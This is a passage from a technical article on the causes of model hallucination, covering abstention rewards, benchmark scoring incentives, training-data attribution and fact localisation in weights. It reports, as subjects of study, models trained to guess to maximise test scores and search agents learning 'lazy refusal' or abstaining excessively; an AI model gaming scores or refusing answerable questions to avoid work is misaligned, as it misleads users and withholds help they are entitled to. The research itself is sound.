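| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Abstention scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| No | None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

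When given documents, the model that could abstain without penalty gave 29 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the one trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and 8 points fewer right ones. For most uses that is a good trade. Compared with the released model, the right-or-wrong reward reduced false answers when the model had documents to work from and increased them when it had to rely on memory.

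Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. By the same arithmetic, scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should make answering worthwhile above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence. As the score rose, wrong answers on CRAG with documents fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%.

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But they judge the results by net score, which is what that reward trains the model to maximize. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would do better, scoring 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6 for the model trained with 0. A developer therefore has to decide how bad a wrong answer is before choosing the reward.

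The training transferred fairly well to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly. Wei and colleagues had also fine-tuned a version on example answers, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions it couldn't get right. That version, by contrast, abstained on 91% of the mathematics problems, though Llama had solved 83% of them before that fine-tuning. Testing only on the original kind of question would not have revealed this failure.

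Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, doesn't ask the model to abstain. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it reaches p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules don't always favor that answer. With a logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn at most −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong would earn 0 if the model gave it zero confidence.

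The last row of the earlier table shows the results for this method. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other question sets. Its average calibration error on new subjects was 0.21, about half the base model's but still large enough that a user who saw "90% confident" should not take the number literally. The method's advantage is that users can set their own thresholds.

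Work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce the number of right answers lost when models are trained to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, *KARL* (2026) reports that earlier methods still make models refuse too often and lower their accuracy.

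Agents that search for information can also learn to refuse questions because refusing takes much less work than a long search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". Its method estimates how often the model can answer each training question and adjusts the reward for abstaining on that question accordingly. Training can also make a model abstain too much. If it abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts in a GRPO group get the same reward, so comparing them doesn't push the model back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about collapses in this kind of training.

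### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has given the most specific account, in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. The card describes giving the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including some with disabled tools, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. This is close to what Shi and colleagues did with mathematics. OpenAI did not publish the data, the rewards, or a version of GPT-5 without this training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from it. OpenAI's published rules for its models also rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify by how much.

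Google does not appear to have explained how it cut the hallucination rate of its Gemini models on AA-Omniscience from 88% to 4% in about a year. The earlier part of that fall came almost entirely from the models declining to answer more often. A change in rewards would produce that, but so could better fine-tuning data or a separate check before the model answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score, but Anthropic does not seem to have published a training method for reducing hallucinations either.

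Meta has been more open about its methods. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining. Most of the *TruthRL* researchers also worked at Meta, though this doesn't mean that a Meta product uses the method.

### Whether the tests have changed

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because developers select models by their scores on popular tests, and most of these tests reward guessing. In 2025 they reviewed ten such tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could score below an answer containing a falsehood.

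Their 2026 experiment shows how this could discourage a developer from adopting a repair. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice, and had each model abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% while its net score rose from 43 to 52, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would reject the repair. When the prompt stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the repair improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

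Artificial Analysis has since added AA-Omniscience to its main index, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would gain from answering one more question only if it were at least 57% likely to be right. If only accuracy counted, any guess would help. Other parts of the index still reward guessing. For example, HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions that counts for another 10%, gives credit only for right answers.

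The new formula can also lower a model's score when the model learns more. Suppose a model gets 2,370 of the 3,000 questions right and 360 wrong, and abstains on 270, which is roughly the record of Claude Fable 5.2. If it then learned the answers to 30 of the questions on which it had abstained, its accuracy would rise by one point, which would add 0.10 to its index score. But its 360 errors would be a larger share of the questions it did not get right, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14. Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

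### How much the incentives explain

The experiments by Kang, Wei and their colleagues leave little doubt that rewards can teach a model to guess or to abstain. It is less clear that popular tests led developers to choose the wrong rewards. Kalai and colleagues show that a test-taker who wants the highest score should guess, but they do not show how any company chose its rewards. They say in OpenAI's summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk, although the 2026 version added experiments. Developers may also have a commercial reason to prefer models that answer, if customers dislike hearing "I don't know".

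The incentive explanation also accounts less well for some of the evidence. Base models produce false answers before anyone rewards them, so scoring can at most explain why the behaviour persists or gets worse. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can cause errors even when guesses aren't scored. Telling models the scoring rules helped only partly in the 2026 experiment, though it should have fixed the problem if they guessed only to do well under unknown rules. When the prompt stated a penalty equivalent to one point per error, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

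This last result doesn't rule out incentives in earlier training as a cause, since a model that has learned to be overconfident may stay overconfident when the rules change. On balance, right-or-wrong rewards are a well-supported cause of guessing in models trained on them. Only the developers of commercial models could test whether these rewards account for most of those models' false answers, by retraining the same base model with different rewards.

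Even a successful test of this kind would not show where in the model the behaviour arises. Reducing wrong answers from 54% to 19% through retraining shows that the model can be trained to behave differently. But reinforcement learning can change weights throughout the model, and several different changes could produce the same result. The model may have become better at telling which of its answers are doubtful, or it may have already had that information and begun to act on it.

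Wei and colleagues favour the first explanation, but one of their results gives some support to the second. Before any further training, they sampled many answers to each question from Llama and took the most common one. As the number of samples grew, the model gave fewer wrong answers, more right ones and more abstentions. Its outputs therefore already contained some information about which answers to trust. Some researchers also report neurons linked to hallucination that exist before post-training. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to look inside the model before and after the further training.

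## Tracing a false answer to the training data

An investigator can also work backwards from the false answer to the texts the model may have learned it from. If some web page gave 15 June as Kalai's birthday, finding that page would explain the error far more specifically than a retraining experiment could. The investigator can search the training corpus for text that matches the answer, or use training data attribution, which uses the model itself to estimate how much each training text contributed to the answer.

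### Searching the corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data for passages from an OLMo model's answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from pretraining and all later stages.

The tool uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. For each word in the answer, it looks up where the text starting at that word would fall in the list. The longest matching passage must begin at one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup is enough to find it. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by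 the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The slowest steps take about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

A match proves that the training data contained those words in that order. For example, when OLMo linked the Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same wording in training documents and gave the address of the original web page. But a match doesn't show that the claim is true or that the model learned it from those documents, and Liu and colleagues warn users against both conclusions. The corpus may contain the same fact in many other wordings, so the model might have given the same answer without the matching pages.

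Finding no match is also weak evidence. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses the same kind of index and notes that an exact-match count is only a minimum. A curly quotation mark or a moved line break can hide a copy, and an index that is offline also returns nothing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace fails to find the source of longer pieces of code if someone has renamed the variables. For Kalai's birthday, an investigator would have to try "15 June", "June 15th" and many other forms. A search for "15-06" alone would return many pages unrelated to Kalai.

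### What searches find behind false answers

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela et al., 2025) looked for the sources of hallucinations by checking whether training corpora contained the correct fact, the false one or neither. The results depended heavily on the subject.

Invented software packages were the easiest to trace. Ravichander and colleagues gave models programming questions and checked whether the packages imported in the models' code were in the official index of Python packages. OLMo imported 73 different packages that were not in the index, and 28 of them (38%) appeared in its training data. Llama 3 70B imported 29 such packages, and 21 of them (72%) appeared in C4, a public collection of English web pages.

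The original text behind these apparently copied errors was often correct in its own setting. In the matching documents for a sample of packages, the researchers found names of files in a programmer's own project, outdated packages and code in other programming languages. Some were real packages that the index lists under another name. For example, "rest_framework" counted as a hallucination, although the import works once a programmer has installed "djangorestframework". Deleting all these documents would remove a lot of good code from the corpus.

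Searches for invented historical meetings gave nearly the opposite result. One prompt asked about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Ravichander and colleagues searched for 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that each pair's names rarely appeared in the same document. The models therefore probably had no account of such a meeting to copy, true or false.

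When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the C4 dataset often contained a Wikipedia article with the correct university. This resembles the failed recall that Calderon and colleagues found, and there may be no false text to remove. In summaries by the better models, 83 of 100 errors came from mishandling the article in the prompt, so searching the training data would be the wrong way to trace them.

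Of the eight models whose invented packages the researchers traced, only OLMo had public training data. They used C4 as a stand-in for the Llama models' data and another web collection for OpenAI's. They did not remove any documents and retrain the models, so the percentages show where the names occur but not whether those documents caused the errors.

### How often the corpus mentions a fact

A corpus search can also count how often a fact appears, which is a fairly good guide to whether a model will know it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when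 there were about 10,000.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, once on all of C4 and once on C4 without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them. Accuracy changed little on questions that had few, because the model trained on all of C4 did badly on those too.

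The experiment is good evidence that frequency matters, but it is far from tracing an individual answer, because it removed about 30% of C4. The counts are also rough. In a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Newer work mostly supports the link. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites two retraining experiments from 2026 in which removing or anonymising names prevented models from learning facts, though one also found that such mentions do not fully explain what a model learns. It cites another study in which models recalled facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in the corpus, partly by falling back on common answers. A model that falls back on common answers will sometimes be right by luck and will otherwise hallucinate. *Long-Tail Knowledge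 in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a literature survey, concludes that failures on rarely mentioned facts persist even though larger models do better on average.

Frequent mentions can also cause errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that models are more confident and consistent the more often the names in a question and an answer appear together in text, even when the answer is wrong. Methods for detecting hallucinations did barely better than chance on the most strongly associated pairs. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes how a frequent association can override the correct one even if the model has the relevant knowledge. For example, a senator's name might often appear alongside the name of a university where the senator once gave a speech. A search for both names would return many pages, all of which could be accurate.

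### Estimating the influence of a text

An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates how an answer's probability would change if developers added or removed one training text and retrained the model. It makes this estimate from the finished model's gradients, without retraining. The gradient for a text lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on that text would rise if the weight increased. Training on the text moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss.

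The calculation starts with the gradients for the training text and for the answer under investigation. If they point in similar directions, training on the text also makes the answer more likely. But the rest of the corpus also constrains the weights. The Hessian, a table of how the average loss curves as the weights change, measures how strongly the corpus resists a change in each direction. For a training text z and an answer q,

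influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the effect of z in directions where small changes to the weights would sharply raise the loss on the corpus. Dividing the result by the number of training texts gives the estimated rise in the answer's log-probability from adding one more copy of z. Removing a copy has the same estimated effect with the opposite sign.

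Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply the method at this scale. It uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million, plus a correction of about a million more.

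The formula also assumes that training has reached the point of lowest loss, which rarely happens with language models. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the scores more modestly, as the effect of a small nudge to the finished model with a penalty for moving far from its current weights. EK-FAC estimated this effect better than a plain comparison of gradients. The researchers did not check the estimates against full retraining, which would have required too much computation.

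Influence was spread over many texts. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. No text scored above 1 for any of the eight answers that the researchers plotted for the largest model, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

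They also found that influence depends heavily on word order. In a test with an invented country, a text that named the country's first president after describing the office had a large influence on a prompt in the same order. If the name came first, the influence was much lower. A page beginning "15 June is the birthday of" might therefore get a low score for a question that names the person first, even though the page states the relevant fact. Grosse and colleagues caution that full training may carry knowledge across word orders in ways their method misses.

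### Texts that state a fact and texts that affect the answer

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method that comes closer to comparing gradients directly. It rescales each part of a gradient by its typical size during training, then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection. It uses a simplified approximation of the Hessian to reduce the weight of patterns that many texts or questions share. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length and measures how closely the direction of the text's gradient matches that of the answer's. Because this scaling removes differences in gradient length, the scores can rank texts but no longer estimate how much the answer's probability would change.

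The compression made it possible to score every passage in a real pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4 and stored the compressed gradients of all 365 million passages, which took up 87 terabytes. They used 5,415 factual prompts to compare TrackStar with BM25, which searches only for matching words.

| Method | Prompts with a passage stating the fact in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step |
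|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but those passages had less effect on the model. The measure in the last column may exaggerate this difference, because it shows the effect of training the finished model on a passage again. If the model learned a fact early in training, another passage stating it may have little effect, even if the model needed such passages to learn the fact. Chang and colleagues mention this saturation as a possible reason for some of their results. They also found that passages that state a fact and passages that influence the model overlap more as models improve.

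They then traced the model's wrong answers to 1,592 prompts. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the ten most influential passages supported the model's answer. Many of these supported answers were correct in another sense, so the figure does not show that more than a quarter of the errors came from false text. For example, the answer key placed Victoria Park in Australia, while the model placed it in the United Kingdom, which also has a Victoria Park. The key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model answered "actor".

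Partial matches were much more common. Some passages mentioned the subject or the wrong answer, and others shared only part of a name. When the model gave the language of "Présent" as English instead of French, one influential passage repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages". The passage contains no false claim about "Présent". It may have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about language, but nobody tested this by removing the passage and retraining the model.

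### Whether the scores can be trusted

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that several influence methods did poorly even on small fine-tuning sets. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to label the emotion in a sentence, using 1,000 examples in five categories. They expected the most influential example for a test sentence to come from the same category. The influence methods picked an example from that category 27–33% of the time, while a simple comparison of the model's internal activations did so 88.5% of the time. In another test, 20 of 250 examples were harmful instructions. The influence methods ranked a harmful example as most influential at most 7.3% of the time for Llama, slightly worse than choosing at random.

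They give three reasons. Researchers add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and in a large model this constant can outweigh the information the Hessian contains. The gradients also depend on when training stopped. The most fundamental reason is that a large change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behaviour much. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful examples moved its weights about as far as fine-tuning it on harmless ones, but only the harmful examples undid its safety training.

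These are serious problems, though the test partly assumes its conclusion. The most influential example may well come from the same category, but it doesn't have to. A method that simply finds similar texts will do well on this test.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided much of this ambiguity by planting invented facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on made-up functions that always return the same value, so only the documents about a function could have taught the model its value. The test questions used a format that did not appear in those documents. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the right documents ranked in the top 50. TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Comparing internal activations, the method that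 did best in Li and colleagues' tests, did badly throughout.

Repeating a planted fact therefore made its sources harder to find. Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the standard loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the standard loss is 1 − p times that of an alternative loss, the negative log-odds. At p = 0.99, the token that states the planted fact gets a hundredth of the weight it would have under the alternative. Averaging over the document then dilutes its contribution with those of irrelevant words. Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one configuration with 50 documents per fact, these changes increased the share of the right documents that a simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%.

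This is close to the clearest case of successful tracing. The model repeated a fiction from its training data, and the method found every copy. But the model had learned the fiction through fine-tuning on a small data set, and the researchers already knew the sources existed.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three influence methods on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given fact or grammatical pattern. Retraining without those sentences could confirm that they had taught the model the fact or pattern. The texts that the methods ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern. The researchers describe this as the first systematic check of its kind for pretraining, and it covers only correct answers.

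In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) work backwards from a model's output. They briefly train the model towards that output and away from it, then measure which training texts become easier or harder to predict. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem".

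### Why false answers are the hard case

This example shows how a copied error differs from a guess. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge because 40 web pages repeat the same misprint. It also gives the wrong birthday for Ana Verrel, whose birthday is not in the training data. The names and numbers in the table are invented, but the scores use the scale from Grosse and colleagues.

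| Invented example | Copied error | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | The bridge opened in 1921 (in fact 1911) | Verrel's birthday is 15 June (in fact 2 October) |
| Closest texts | 40 pages with the misprint, 0.05 each | 40 pages about other people named Verrel, 0.003 each |
| Their total influence | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| More distant texts | 10,000 pages on when other bridges opened, 0.00002 each | 1 million pages with other people's birthdays, 0.000002 each |
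| Their total influence | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Answer's probability before and after removing the 40 closest texts | 60%, then 8% | 2%, then 1.8% |

The last row multiplies the starting probability by e⁻² for the bridge and by e^(−0.12) for Verrel. Adding up scores is only an approximation, and a poor one for large changes. Still, the investigator of the bridge has only 40 pages to correct, and correcting them would probably fix the answer if other pages give 1911. For Verrel, the 40 highest-scoring pages explain very little, and the probability that 15 June loses would mostly go to other wrong dates. Removing the million birthday pages might stop the model from guessing dates, but it would also destroy its knowledge of real birthdays.

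An influence score can only rank texts in the training data, so it cannot identify a missing page as the cause. The investigator has to infer that a page is missing from failed searches and low counts. A high singleton rate makes such gaps more likely but does not show which facts are missing. The ranking will still put some text first, such as a page about another Verrel, and someone expecting to find a cause in the data could easily mistake that text for it.

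Retraining would settle many of these questions, but it is far too expensive for a large model. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus is about 2,600 times the size of the largest one that Sindlinger and colleagues used. One retraining run might also not be enough. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of removing a single text depends heavily on the randomness of training. Even with the same texts, one run might produce a model that usually answers 15 June, and the next a model that usually answers another date. The investigator would need several runs with the text and several without it to separate the text's effect from chance.

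False answers can also come from post-training. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorise false answers they generate during this stage. A search of the pretraining corpus would miss these answers, so an investigator would also need records of what the model generated during post-training. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, and they consider it an important problem for future work to extend influence methods to cover pretraining and post-training together.

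Outsiders can't trace a false answer to the training data of most commercial models, because the developers keep that data secret. Anyone can compute DeepSeek-V3's gradients for "15-06", but there is no public corpus to compare them with. An outsider can carry out both procedures on an OLMo model, but the results would explain OLMo's errors, not DeepSeek's.

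## Looking for the stored fact in the weights

Outsiders can't search DeepSeek's training text, but they can search the model's published weights. If particular weights held a wrong birthday for Kalai, finding them would explain the error and show what to correct. Researchers have mostly developed the search methods on facts that models get right, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

### Feedforward layers as a memory

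Many of these searches focus on the feedforward layers. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that such a layer works as a memory of keys and values. Niu, Liu and colleagues explain this idea in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), which criticises what others built on it. A neuron's incoming weights are the key, which determines what patterns in the text activate the neuron. Its outgoing weights are the value, which the neuron adds to the vector to make some next tokens more likely. The keys that Geva and colleagues found were easy to interpret but shallow. One, for example, matched a period of time ending in the letter "a".

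In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that a fact such as the capital of Canada depends on only two to five neurons. To find them, they gradually raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and added up the resulting changes in the right answer's probability. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many prompts for the same fact. When they set these neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely and other answers hardly changed.

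The drop in the right answer's probability is partly a result of how the neurons were chosen. For a single neuron, the small changes add up to the whole effect of switching it off, so Dai and colleagues selected neurons by roughly the effect they then tested for. The lack of change in other answers is better evidence that the neurons were related to that fact in particular.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a method called causal tracing. It measures which of the model's intermediate vectors carry the information needed for an answer. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", it works as follows:

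1. Run the prompt normally and save the vector at every token and layer. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.80.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.05.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one vector with the saved one and let the rest of the calculation continue. Record how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.
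4. Do the same for every other token and layer.

The total effect is the probability in the normal run minus the probability in the noisy run, which is 0.75 here. The indirect effect of a vector is the probability after restoring that vector minus the probability in the noisy run. The numbers in this table are invented and assume a model with 48 layers.

| Restored vector | Probability of "Paris" | Indirect effect | Share of the total effect |
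|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | – | – |
| "Tower", layer 15 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 40% |
| "Tower", layer 40 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 4% |
| "in", layer 15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1% |
| "in", layer 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 80% |

At layer 15, the useful information is at the last token of the subject. By layer 40 it has moved to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The shares add up to more than 100% because restoring an early vector also repairs later ones that depend on it.

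Meng and colleagues ran this procedure on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring only what the feedforward steps had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention steps. They concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the model recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

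Causal tracing locates activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt. To test whether the facts were in the weights of those middle layers, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME. It treats a feedforward layer's outgoing weights as a table W that turns a key k into a value v. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME searches for a value v that produces the answer "Rome", then changes the table to

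W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. C records how keys vary across ordinary text, and using its inverse limits the change for other subjects. In a test of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took their results to confirm that middle feedforward layers are important for storing facts. But they also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, which is a much looser claim than saying each fact has its own place.

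### Where tracing and editing disagree

If tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the feedforward layers and then used ROME to edit one layer at a time.

Tracing barely predicted where edits would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

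ROME edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, which could make the result look stronger than it is. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt like those used in tracing, a goal with little practical use.

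Both findings can be true because an edit can change the model's answer without changing the layers that produced the original one. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 2 to the score for "Paris", and an edit makes layer 12 add 10 to the score for "Rome". If these are the only two candidates, "Rome" now has a 98% chance at a temperature of 1, even though tracing would have correctly found "Paris" in layers 5 to 7. An edit to an earlier layer could also succeed, by changing the input to layers 5 to 7. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, "and it happens that some do".

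Later work suggests that the relationship between tracing and editing depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation between tracing and editing results across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified.

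The result of a trace can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". Someone who wanted to edit a single layer would have three candidates for one fact. Researchers still use tracing widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes localisation followed by intervention as an established procedure, and lists ROME and two later editing methods that use tracing.

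### What a successful intervention proves

Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar instead of facts. In BERT, an older language model, they found one neuron important for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely too. It had the same effect on "scattered", which is not plural but often comes before plural nouns. They argue that such neurons hold patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

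Switching off the neurons rarely changed the model's answer. In the grammar tests, it flipped at most 5.2% of predictions. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 2% to 48% of the time, depending on the model and data. For someone repairing a model, this low success rate matters more than whether the stored patterns count as "knowledge".

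ROME changes answers far more reliably, but the change may not carry over to related prompts. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". This is a demanding test, since unedited models also have trouble recalling facts in reverse. A clearer failure followed an edit from "dentist" to "lawyer", after which the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. Narrow edits like these are one of several side effects of changing the weights.

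Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether successfully editing part of a model shows that a behaviour is located there. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple edit to those heads made answers more truthful, and the same kind of edit worked much less well on 16 random heads. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could for each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They then edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the full fine-tuning, and the probes had not ranked any of those five heads highly.

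Truthfulness is a general tendency, so this doesn't directly refute claims about where a model stores a single fact. But it does show that a successful edit is weak evidence of where something is stored unless someone has tried equally good edits elsewhere.

The best recent evidence for localisation concerns people and places rather than individual facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that activated strongly and consistently across different prompts about the same subject. They found one for Barack Obama in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying its activation by −3 cut the recall score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found a similar selective effect for 131 of 200 popular subjects.

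Yona and colleagues also tested whether one neuron could make the model recall facts about a subject the prompt did not name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X a vector averaged over all subjects, and switched on the missing subject's neuron. For 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they used another subject's neuron. They chose the neuron strength that worked best for each subject, which probably inflates the result. The effects were weaker in other models.

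These neurons seem to identify the subject, while the facts about it depend on other parts of the model. Switching off the Obama neuron affects the model's answers about both his spouse and his birthplace, so it would be the wrong place to correct only one of those facts.

### Why facts have no single place

A model has to represent far more features than it has neurons. A feature is anything the model represents separately, such as a person, a topic or grammatical number. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 348,160 feedforward neurons, but its training text must have mentioned many more people, places and works than that. Models can fit in more features by representing each one as a pattern across several neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. Researchers call this superposition.

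In this invented example, a model represents three features with two neurons. To detect a feature, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in the feature's pattern and adds the results. The feature is treated as present if the total is above 0.5.

| Feature | Pattern (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Own score when present | Eiffel Tower score | Own score with neuron 1 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
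| Eiffel Tower | 0.8, 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Jazz | 0.8, −0.6 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Tax law | −1, 0 | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.00 |

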